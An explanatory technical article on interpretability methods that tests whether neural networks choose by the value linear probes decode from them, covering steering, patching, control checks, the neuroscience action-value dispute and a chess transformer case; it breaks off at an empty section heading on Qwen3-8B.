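# Testing whether a neural network chooses by the value that can be decoded from it

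## Value, probes and what it means to choose by value

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how they produce its output. In networks that play games, control robots or shop on simulated websites, researchers can often use a very simple formula to compute value, meaning how good a situation or an option is, from the network's internal activity. A network can contain all the information needed to compute an option's value and still choose on other grounds, so the formula alone does not show that the network rates each option and takes the one with the highest rating. Testing whether it does usually requires experiments that alter its internal activity while it runs.

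### Hidden states, directions and probes

A network processes an input in layers. At each layer, and at each position in the input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word), it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state:

h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

In large models, n is in the thousands. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received. The state at a late layer is therefore a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A vector that an experimenter adds at one layer carries through to later layers unless something in them cancels it.

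A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space. The dot product gives the position of a hidden state along it, up to the length of w:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A linear probe turns this position into an estimate of some quantity v by adding a constant:

v̂ = w·h + b

Experimenters choose w and b to fit examples for which they already know v, leave the network unchanged, and check the probe on new examples. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe of this form to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probe was fitted to predict task progress, measured as the fraction of the task remaining. At an early layer, it accounted for 95 percent of the variation in that fraction.

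A direction w can be used to change a network's hidden state h as well as to read from it. Steering adds a multiple of w to the hidden state during a run, so that h becomes h + αw. Ablation removes the hidden state's component along w, so that h becomes h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Patching replaces all or part of the hidden state with the corresponding numbers from a run on another input.

### State value, action value and policy

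The standard definitions of value come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s; *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, gives it in this form. Write G for the return, the total reward still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less. Two expected values of G matter here, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines both for an agent that follows a given policy:

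V(s) = E[G | s]

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

V is the state value, the return to expect from situation s. Q is the action value, the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to its policy. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

If two actions have values 4 and 6, and the policy takes the worse one three times out of four, the state value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5. This number is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so a network could represent it perfectly and still be unable to use it to rank the two actions. To choose by value, a network needs either action values or the state values of the situations the actions lead to.

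To fit a value probe, experimenters also have to assign each option a number, and studies do this differently. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested language models as agents in two settings. On a five-by-five grid, they scored each move by the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal, on a map that counted unseen cells as free. In a simulated web shop, they had the model continue 40 times from each candidate click and averaged the final rewards. The shop score is an action value in the strict sense, an estimate of the reward this particular model would go on to earn. The grid score describes a perfect navigator with the same map, and a model that tends to walk in circles would earn much less. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses episode outcomes as its target and does not assume that this target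 satisfies the equations of a true value function. A finding that value is decodable is therefore always about some stand-in for value, and the network might rate its options by a different one.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis under test is that the network scores each alternative and that the scores settle which one it selects. In symbols, the network computes a number u(a) for every available option, u(a) rises with the option's value, and

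selected option = the a with the largest u(a)

If the network chooses with some randomness, a higher score only makes an option more likely to be chosen. The hypothesis is false if the network compares scores that measure something other than value, or if it compares nothing and responds to the situation directly with an action that training has linked to it.

Good performance does not rule out either failure. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as finding a policy that maximises expected total reward. That aim does not require the agent to compute expected reward when it acts. Kang's lecture slides, *Policy Gradient Methods*, contrast methods that learn action values and select by them with methods that learn a policy able to select "without consulting a value function", although a value function may still help train the policy. Designers who wrote the selection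 rule by hand know which kind they have, but a large network that learned its own way of choosing has to be tested.

### Quality and cheapness

For example, suppose a network chooses what to buy and represents each option by two numbers, quality q and cheapness c. The true value of an option is q + c, but the network picks the option with the higher q.

| | Quality q | Cheapness c | True value q + c | Probe's estimate | Network's choice |
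|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | picked |
| Option B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | |

The hidden state for an option is the pair (q, c). A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 computes q + c, so it decodes the values of A and B exactly, as 4 and 6, and ranks B first. The network picks A. If the cheapness of B rises from 4 to 40 and its quality stays the same, the decoded value of B rises from 6 to 42. The network still picks A, because its choice does not depend on c for either option.

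Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove that decodability does not imply use, with a construction almost the same as the shopping example. The hidden state holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the output depends only on the sign of Z. A readout recovers M exactly, but changing M never changes the output. The shopping example is more misleading because quality is part of value, so the network's choices often agree with value.

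If q and c for both options are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the network picks the lower-value option on a quarter of all pairs. This happens only when the cheapness difference points the opposite way from the quality difference and is the larger of the two, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. An observer who saw a perfect value probe and a network that picked the higher-value option three times in four could easily attribute the remaining quarter to noise. Quality and value favor different options in the pair A and B, and only on such pairs would a network that chooses by quality pick differently from one that chooses by value.

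In this example, choosing by value means choosing by the sum q + c alone. Options (3, 1) and (1, 3) would then tie, and an extra unit of cheapness would help an option exactly as much as an extra unit of quality.

### Decodability, control and natural use

The literature tends to conflate three claims about a candidate value direction: that value can be decoded, that moving along the direction changes choices, and that the network's ordinary choices depend on value. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a network without the others.

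Decodability is the weakest. Su and Zhang call a quantity decodable if some readout in a given family recovers it to within a given error tolerance. This makes decodability "a property of a reader", in the words of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of language models that reason step by step. A failed probe therefore proves little, because the quantity may be present in a form that a linear readout cannot pick up. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, cite a case from neuroscience, where the signals leaving the retina carry object identity in such a form. They also describe the opposite possibility, a state that holds highly relevant information in an easily decoded format but plays no part in behaviour, as is true of cheapness in the example.

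A successful probe can also be weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed a robot's instruction to ask for an apple, although the object moved in the demonstration was a pear. Their accurate early-layer probe gave nearly the same progress reading as before, so it had most likely been tracking only the camera images. They therefore reserve "strong decodability" for a probe that stays accurate, without refitting, after a change to the inputs that the quantity depends on.

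Control is the ability to change choices by moving the hidden state along the direction. A quantity can be decodable along a direction that doesn't give this control. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered the robot model toward a state of greater progress at the first layer of its language component. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot's movements came no closer to those made at that later stage. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests a direction that separates prompts about realized gains and losses from prompts about unrealized ones. When a Gemma language model was steered along it at four positive strengths, the median change in bet size was zero, and steering in opposite directions did not produce opposite effects. Both negative results concern particular directions at particular layers, so they don't rule out that each model uses the same quantity represented elsewhere.

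Anyone who claims that a direction has control must also specify what it controls. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes an intervention that greatly changed which candidate answer a model mentioned next. But the model's final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the intervention.

Natural use means that the network's ordinary, undisturbed choices depend on the quantity. The声明 "the network chooses by value" is a claim of natural use, which control does not establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that steering identifies a "control handle", a vector that shifts the output when added under the conditions tested. The vector may mix several concepts, or work by a route that the network does not ordinarily take. They sort evidence by the computer scientist Judea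 Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (on this very input, would B have been different had A been different?). Probing provides evidence of association and steering provides evidence of intervention, but the claim that a network picked an option because of its value is counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports.

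Some researchers treat control and natural use as the same thing. Bhardwaj and colleagues define steerability as "whether the model uses this signal for decision-making", which treats a steering test as a test of use. Su and Zhang also define use by intervention, so that a classifier uses M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. This definition works for their construction, where M and Z are separate numbers. It is ambiguous for the shopping network, because an experimenter can set q + c to 7 by raising either quality or cheapness, and only raising quality can change the choice. An experimenter who intervenes on a composite quantity like value therefore has to specify which ingredients to change.

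A probe can accurately decode some quantities that the network does not seem to use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Many task variables were linearly decodable from the hidden states, but ablating the corresponding directions affected performance about as little as ablating random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes accurately decoded the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. At middle layers, patching object positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Searching only where a probe does well can therefore miss places that affect the choice.

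Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not show that the network did not use the information, since a second copy or another pathway may have taken over. A probe can also be useful to people even if the network does not use the information it decodes. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* treats as a separate question whether a readout can pick the better movement from several that a robot policy proposes. If it can, experimenters who use it are choosing by value, even though the policy may not be.

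## Why value can be decoded from a network that does not use it

The robot policies in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* learned by imitating recorded movements, which did not require them to estimate success. Yet a linear probe on one of them, π0.5, accounted for 74 percent of the variation in a target computed from how each episode ended. Value becomes decodable for several reasons, most of which would apply even to a network that never compared its options.

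### A detailed description of the situation contains its value

For a fixed policy, the state value V(s) depends only on the situation s. A hidden state that describes the situation fully therefore determines the value, and the remaining question is whether a linear readout can extract it. Suppose a network moves an agent around a five-by-five grid, and its hidden state has 25 numbers, one per cell, with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other. A probe whose weight for each cell is that cell's value gives exactly

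w·h = V(current cell)

If the experimenter moves the goal to another corner and refits the weights, the probe can decode the new goal's values from the same hidden states, even if the network has never pursued that goal. This is possible because the hidden states encode location, and the experimenter supplies the value of each location during fitting. Testing the probe on cells left out of the fitting would reveal this, because the fitting does not set the weights for those cells.

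The robot study has this problem. DINOv2 and CLIP are general image models that turn pictures into lists of numbers and control nothing, yet probes on them accounted for 69 and 67 percent of the variation in the target. A random projection, which learns nothing, reached 56 percent. On tasks that the probe had not seen, the figures were 55 percent for π0.5, 51 for each of the image models and 39 for the random projection. This breadth weakens the result as evidence of choosing by value, though the paper counts it as a strength because the finding doesn't depend on one model. DINOv2 has no options to choose among, so whatever the probe found there cannot be a score that determines a choice, and π0.5 added only four or five points to it.

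The same study also used the probe outside the policy, to help choose among movements the policy proposed. π0.5 proposed 16 short movements, a simulator played each one out, and a selector picked one based partly on the probe's score. On a plate-pushing task this raised success to 44.3 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for a random pick among the proposals and 26.7 percent for the policy's own choice. But the selector also favored movements that succeeded or earned reward in the simulator, so the gain can't be attributed to the probe alone.

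A decoder may also fit well because its target is easy to predict. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers that learn to navigate a new environment from a record of earlier steps in their input. Its decoder predicted a value that is multiplied by a factor γ with each step away from the reward, and the error was lowest at γ = 0.4. At that setting, value falls to 16 percent of its peak after two steps and to 6 percent after three, so it could hardly guide an agent farther away. The paper concludes that the transformers' strategy may depend more on learning the layout of the environment than on learning a value function.

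### A policy carries traces of value

Value can also leak into the hidden state from the choice. Consider an agent that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, equal to τ times the entropy of its policy. Let Q and V include the future bonuses. The best policy for this agent, often called soft-optimal, is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The state value is τ times the logarithm of the denominator:

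V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Taking the logarithm of the policy then gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

V is the same for every option, so it cancels from the choice margin:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ

With τ = 1 and action values of 4 and 6, V is about 6.13 and the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. Action values of 104 and 106 give the same probabilities. The policy therefore shows how much better one option is than another, but not how good either one is.

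Many networks score each option a with a dot product u_a·h, where u_a is the option's output weights and h is the last hidden state. If the policy is soft-optimal with temperature τ, a probe with w = τ(u_a − u_b) recovers the difference in action value between options a and b exactly, but this probe is the difference between the network's own output weights for the two options, multiplied by τ. It would work equally well on a network that had memorised the moves of a soft-optimal agent and never computed a value. Most trained agents are not soft-optimal, but they tend to pick better options more often, which is enough for a probe on a late layer to predict value from the choice the network has already made.

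A network's mistakes help to show whether a probe reads value or only the network's choice. When the network picks the worse option, a probe that reads the choice will also rank the options wrongly. In Luo and colleagues' agents, the right order could often be decoded from the hidden states even when the agents chose the worse option, which is hard to explain if the probe read only the choice.

### Progress, difficulty, position and time

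Even a probe that reads neither the full situation nor the choice may be reading something that merely goes along with value. In the robot study, the target for step t of a successful episode of length T was

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

and the target for every step of a failed episode was 0. Within a success, this is a clock that runs toward the end. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a probe that recognises the task could predict its success rate.

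Neither shortcut explains much of the robot result. Progress through the episode and time remaining each accounted for only 3 percent of the variation, and task identity accounted for none. The researchers also compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20. The main π0.5 probe ordered 94 percent of 4,605 such pairs correctly, while a control that randomly swapped the labels within pairs scored 50 percent. This rules out task and elapsed time as explanations, but physical progress could still explain the result. The moment with the higher target comes from an episode that will succeed, or succeed sooner, so the picture may already show the plate closer to its place.

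A further test kept the picture but replaced the instruction with one that didn't suit the scene. An estimate of success should drop after this change, but the probe's score was higher with the original instruction in only 53.7 percent of pairs. With another fit and another layer, the average shift had the opposite sign. So the probe seems to have tracked mostly the scene, and only loosely whether the scene suited the goal.

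The agent's own behavior can flatter a probe too. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probed trained agents for the state of a hidden automaton, a small machine that steps from one state to another. An agent that keeps the automaton in a few states makes the probe's job easy, whatever the hidden state contains. The paper therefore reports

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where the majority figure is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If one state takes up 90 percent of the time, a probe with 95 percent accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. The researchers also fitted probes on random play, which takes the agent's habits out of the data.

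Hidden states from the same episode or text resemble one another, so a probe can do well on new moments by recognising an episode it was fitted on. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled for this in two language models that reason step by step. Their probes predicted whether a hidden state from the reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into a run that answers immediately. They split the data by question, so that no chain of reasoning supplied both fitting and test examples, and the probes still averaged 0.84 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position within a text needs a separate control, since later words tend to be closer to the answer. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves only what position predicts, so a probe must score higher on the real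 labels than on the shuffled ones to show that it decodes more than position.

### Checks on a probe

Researchers have several standard comparisons for a probe, and each one addresses a different explanation of its success.

| Check | What the experimenter fits the probe to | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same hidden states, with the values in random order | Faults in the fitting or scoring |
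| Control task | The same hidden states, with an arbitrary but constant label for each word, square or product | A probe that memorises its inputs |
| Untrained network | Hidden states from the same architecture with random weights | Value that is available before any learning |
| Raw input features | The input itself, such as word counts or coordinates | Value that a simple formula gets from the input |
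| Separate encoder | Another model's description of the same input | Value that any good description contains |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest check for a probe to pass. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a language model's hidden states identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6 percent accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. But word frequencies alone gave 54.6 percent, nine points less than the hidden states.

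Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. They reasoned that a probe could solve this task only by memorising, so they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added only a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real task, while making the probe far more able to memorise. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was clearly higher on the second.

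*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind the control. Its own probe reached 74 percent on randomly assigned parts of speech, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective. A random label for each word is still a function of the word, so a hidden state that identifies the word contains the information needed to look up the label. The grid network with 25 numbers would fail a control task for the same reason, however simple the probe. A high control score therefore means that the probe could be using a lookup table, which may be in the hidden state as easily as in the probe.

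The untrained network is often the most sobering comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes fitting the same probe to B copies of the network with random weights and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

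With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Probes for positive or negative sentiment in the language model BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Another experiment probed a small language model for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers above them lowered this to 38 percent, and the trained layers raised it only a little.

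For options described in words, the separate encoder is a text-embedding model that reads the same descriptions. If a probe on its output predicts value as well as a probe on the language model that chooses, the probe on the language model may be decoding only the meaning of the text. A probe that passes all five checks is good evidence that the network has learned to represent value, but not that the network uses that representation.

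### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists ran into two of these problems in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change between blocks of trials. Researchers estimate the action values Q₁ and Q₂ from the animal's past choices and rewards, and count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of them. Studies using this kind of analysis had reported that 12 to 40 percent of striatal neurons represent action values.

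*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that slow drift in a neuron's firing rate can make it appear to encode value when it does not. Action values change gradually as the animal learns, firing rates can drift gradually for unrelated reasons, and two such series often correlate by chance. The usual significance test assumes that trials are independent, so it underestimates how often this happens. In simulations, 42 percent of neurons whose firing followed a random walk were classified as action-value neurons, compared with the just under 10 percent expected by chance. Simulated neurons that did encode an action value were classified as action-value neurons at the same rate.

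The results were similar when the researchers paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test identified 36 percent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23 percent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 percent from the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) of rats as encoding action values. Doubling the number of blocks did not help. To correct for this, the researchers required a neuron's activity to correlate better with the action values of its own session than with those of other sessions. In one set of basal ganglia recordings, this cut the share of neurons identified as encoding action values from 32 percent to 3.6 percent. However, the stricter test detected only 29 percent of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

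Their other objection would hold even without drift. They simulated an agent that adjusts its probability of choosing directly and computes no action values, together with neurons that encode this probability. The standard analysis classified 38 percent of these policy neurons as action-value neurons. The probability correlates with Q₁ − Q₂ and therefore with both action values, but noise often pushes one of the two correlations below the threshold, and the analysis treats the undetected correlation as absent. Adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the figure only to 36 percent.

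The remedy here is to look at the sum of the action values as well as the difference, because

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

If the two variances are equal, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should then vary only with the difference, and an action-value neuron should vary with both. In simulations that mixed the reward conditions at random from trial to trial, 32 percent of action-value neurons passed this double test, compared with 5 percent of policy neurons and 0.2 percent of random-walk neurons.

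In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They first checked four stricter tests on simulated neurons with realistic drift and found false positives at about the expected 5 percent. With three of these tests, action-value signals remained significant in seven of the eight rat brain areas, all except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth test, a comparison with other sessions, gave lower figures, though still above chance in several areas. Shin and colleagues consider this test too strict for their data, because their sessions shared a block structure and so had similar action values.

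This answers the objection about drift for most of the areas Shin and colleagues tested, but it does less to answer the objection about policy. Depending on the area, 26 to 63 percent of the neurons that responded to an action value also followed the sum of the two action values, and 13 to 43 percent followed the difference. At most 23 percent responded to an action value alone. Shin and colleagues read this as a population that mixes many value signals. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already pointed out that a neuron might follow any combination aQ₁ + bQ₂, so researchers must decide which weights count as action value before they can test for it. Anyone who fits a value direction in a network must make the same decision. Drift is less of a worry in a network, since an experimenter can reset it and present situations in random order.

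### Decodable quantities off the route to the output

Researchers could not tell from recordings alone whether the brain uses the value signals decoded from it. In artificial networks, they can trace which positions the output depends on, and they have found quantities that can be decoded from a network but that its output does not depend on.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert numbers to another base and report one digit. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

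⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, it is 15. The transformers answered 99.83 percent of new combinations correctly, and probes seemed to find the obvious sequence of steps for computing the formula. At the input position that holds D, they decoded B^D almost perfectly and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96. Fitting the same quantities directly to N, B and D gave R² values of only 0.25 and 0.50, so the result passed the check against raw inputs. The comparison with untrained networks was less favorable, because probes could already decode the quantities substantially from those networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

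Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with what they read there in runs on other inputs. If the output relied on the quotient there, using a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other run differed in D, the answer switched to that run's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output therefore took only the digit position from there, even though probes could find the whole quotient. The network may still divide N by B^D later, in the output positions, whose calculation the researchers did not work out. They suggest that the unused quotient may be there because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that serves the output may also leave traces elsewhere.

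*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* suggests that timing is another reason. It studied an image model that counted squares and rectangles and relied for its final answer on a summary position, which gathers information from the rest of the image. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from this position with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching the position changed the answer only in the last layers. The paper's tentative explanation is that the middle layers were still adding information to the summary position, so later updates could override a patch. By the time the object positions held an accurate count, the summary position had apparently stopped taking information from them.

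Probes give some indication of which units matter to a network's performance. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, compared the units that probes single out in four image-recognition networks with the units whose removal harms performance. They found only a weak relationship, and suggest that linear probes work as well as they do because the two groups partly overlap.

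## Measuring an effect on choice and not on something else

The relevant test of an effect on choice is whether altering a hidden state shifts the network toward one option, named in advance, and away from another. Moving the state along a candidate value direction can also change the value the network predicts, the confidence it expresses, the length of its answer or its ability to do the task, and any of these can change without the network picking a different option. A loss of accuracy after deleting value neurons may likewise reflect only general damage.

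### What cancels in a choice

Suppose a network gives each option a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

If an intervention adds c to every score, the factor exp(c) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same. A network that takes the highest score also makes the same choice as before. The same is true of statistical models of human choice. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for software that fits such models, notes that adding a constant to the utilities of all alternatives does not change the decision maker's choice.

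The choice margin between options A and B keeps only the part that matters to the choice:

m = log π(A) − log π(B) = z_A − z_B

| Intervention | Score of A | Score of B | Choice margin | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Add 3 to both scores | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Double both scores | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Add 3 to B only | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

If option A scores higher than option B, doubling both scores widens the margin but leaves A ahead. A direction that made a network more decisive would have this effect, and an experimenter who tracked the margin of whichever option was already ahead could mistake it for an increase in that option's value. Choosing which option to track beforehand avoids this mistake, because greater decisiveness widens that option's lead in some pairs and its deficit in others.

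The same cancellation can happen inside the network. If the scores are again dot products u_a·h of output weights with the last hidden state, steering by αw changes the margin by

α(u_A − u_B)·w

Adding a direction that has the same dot product with the output weights for A and for B changes both logits equally, so it cannot move the margin at any strength. At earlier layers this is less certain, since later layers may turn an equal push into an unequal one. But there is no reason to expect a direction that encodes how well things are going in general to favor A over B. A test of selection therefore has to raise one option relative to another, for instance by steering only at the words that describe A. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, moved a Gemma model's choices from one extreme almost to the other by adding a direction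 at one task's words and subtracting it at the other's.

### Flip rate and slope

The flip rate is the fraction of decisions in which the network picks a different option with the intervention than without it. If the network chooses with some randomness, repeated runs without the intervention also disagree, so the flip rate has to exceed their rate of disagreement to show an effect. Counting flips toward the steered option separately from flips away from it also helps, since noise produces both.

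The flip rate depends heavily on which decisions the experimenter includes. An intervention that moves every margin by 1 toward B changes the pick only where A was ahead by less than 1, so it could flip half the decisions in one collection and none in another. The change in margin, measured on the same pair with and without steering, does not have this problem. It also removes fixed handicaps, such as the lower probability a language model tends to give a longer answer. But it can be large without changing any pick, so a study of choice needs both measures.

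The dose–response slope summarises what happens as the strength of steering varies. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, fitted a straight line to the average margin between a desired and an undesired answer at several strengths, and called its slope steerability. For strengths α_i and average margins m_i, the slope is

β = Σ_i (α_i − ᾱ)(m_i − m̄) / Σ_i (α_i − ᾱ)²

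where ᾱ and m̄ are the averages of the two lists. If strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give margins of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the slope is 0.7. If they give −0.6, 0.1 and −0.6, the slope is 0, although steering had a large effect at both ends. The full curve is needed to tell this case from one in which steering did nothing.

Averages can also hide differences among examples. A mean rise of 1 in the margin could come from three-quarters of the examples rising by 2 and the rest falling by 2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the fraction of examples that steering moves the wrong way, alongside a slope fitted across seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Comparing slopes between settings is even riskier. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the ratio of two slopes depends on the steering strengths used and becomes unreliable near a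 ceiling. A share of picks cannot exceed 100 percent, so a direction can look weak only because the network already picked the steered option nearly every time. The paper instead measures how far the curve shifts sideways, which shows how much more steering one setting needs for the same result.

### Option order and the size of the gap

Language models often favor an option because of its place in the list. Let d be the network's preference for A over B and p the advantage of coming first. In the simplest case the two add, so the margin of A over B is d + p when A comes first and d − p when it comes second. The average of the two margins is d, and half their difference is p. An experimenter who always lists the steered option first can't tell whether steering raised d or p.

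An option's position often affects a model's choice enough to matter. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four language models each compare 1,200 pairs in both orders, without the option of calling a tie. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, on 24 percent of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53 percent, and the other two models fell in between.

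Running every pair in both orders in the experiment itself is safer than measuring the position bias once and subtracting it, because a model's bias can reverse even between fairly similar tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts in the two orders conflicted, it had favored the first text in 97 percent of cases on the readability task and in only 3 percent on the essays.

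The size of the gap between options matters for a related reason. Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item i has a strength θ_i and

P(i preferred to j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If two options are tied, moving the margin by 1 in favor of one raises its chance of being chosen from 50 to 73 percent. If that option is behind by 5, the same push raises its chance from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. In a test of readability judgments, changing the order of a pair left GPT-5.4-mini's verdict the same for 66 percent of the quarter of pairs with the closest teachers' ratings. For the quarter with ratings farthest apart, the figure was 96 percent.

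Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs is mostly harmless noise, while errors on lopsided pairs reveal a flawed judge. Across their 12 combinations of model and task, consistency on lopsided pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the model reproduced the human ranking, compared with only 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

Their reasoning also applies to steering. A direction that flips only near-ties may encode value weakly, or it may control some habit the network uses to choose between roughly equal options, such as picking the longer text. Flips in lopsided pairs are stronger evidence because they are less likely to happen by accident. Near-ties are more useful for a negative result, since a direction that can't change even those probably doesn't control the choice. Averaging over both kinds of pair would hide which kind the direction flipped.

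### Predicted value and chosen move in a chess network

In one family of chess networks, it is unusually easy to distinguish changing a predicted value from changing a choice, because people wrote the rule for selecting a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the win percentages that Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, assigns to moves. The largest has 270 million parameters in 16 layers and was trained on about 15.3 billion move evaluations from 10 million human games. Given a position and one legal move, it divides its prediction among 128 buckets, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. To play, the researchers run it once for every legal move and choose the move with the highest expected win percentage. Without searching through future moves, the network solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000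 puzzles and played fast online games against humans at grandmaster level.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines how this network represents absolute pins. A piece is in an absolute pin if it can't legally move because it shields its own king from a bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines: a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained network and a probe fitted to random labels. The researchers then patched hidden states along the pin direction, the difference between average hidden states. This often changed which value bucket the network predicted. But when they scored the moves individually under the patch, the recommended move rarely changed.

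Both results can hold if the patch lowers the value of every move by about the same amount. For example, if the three best moves have win percentages of 62, 55 and 48 and the patch lowers each by 3, every prediction lands in a new bucket but the first move is still the best. A pin is a fact about the position, so much of its effect on the chance of winning may be common to most of the available moves and so cancel when the moves are compared. If the network uses pins to choose, the patch should mainly affect particular moves, such as an attack on the pinned piece, relative to moves that ignore the pin. The recommended move might also have stayed the same because one move was usually far ahead. Separating positions by the gap between the best two moves would test that.

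The choice of control direction also mattered. The researchers built a placebo direction for a broader idea, the geometric alignment of a king with a bishop, rook or queen. At the same strength, this direction had a larger effect than the pin direction. The two were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo could not have worked by moving the hidden state along the pin direction. The placebo was a stricter control than a random direction, because a random direction in the network's 1,024-dimensional hidden space will seldom line up with anything the later layers respond to.

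Patching also had its greatest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe read pins best, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. These results make the patch's large effect on predicted value poor evidence that the pin direction determines moves, though they don't show that the network ignores pins when it plays.

### The value axis in Qwen3-8B

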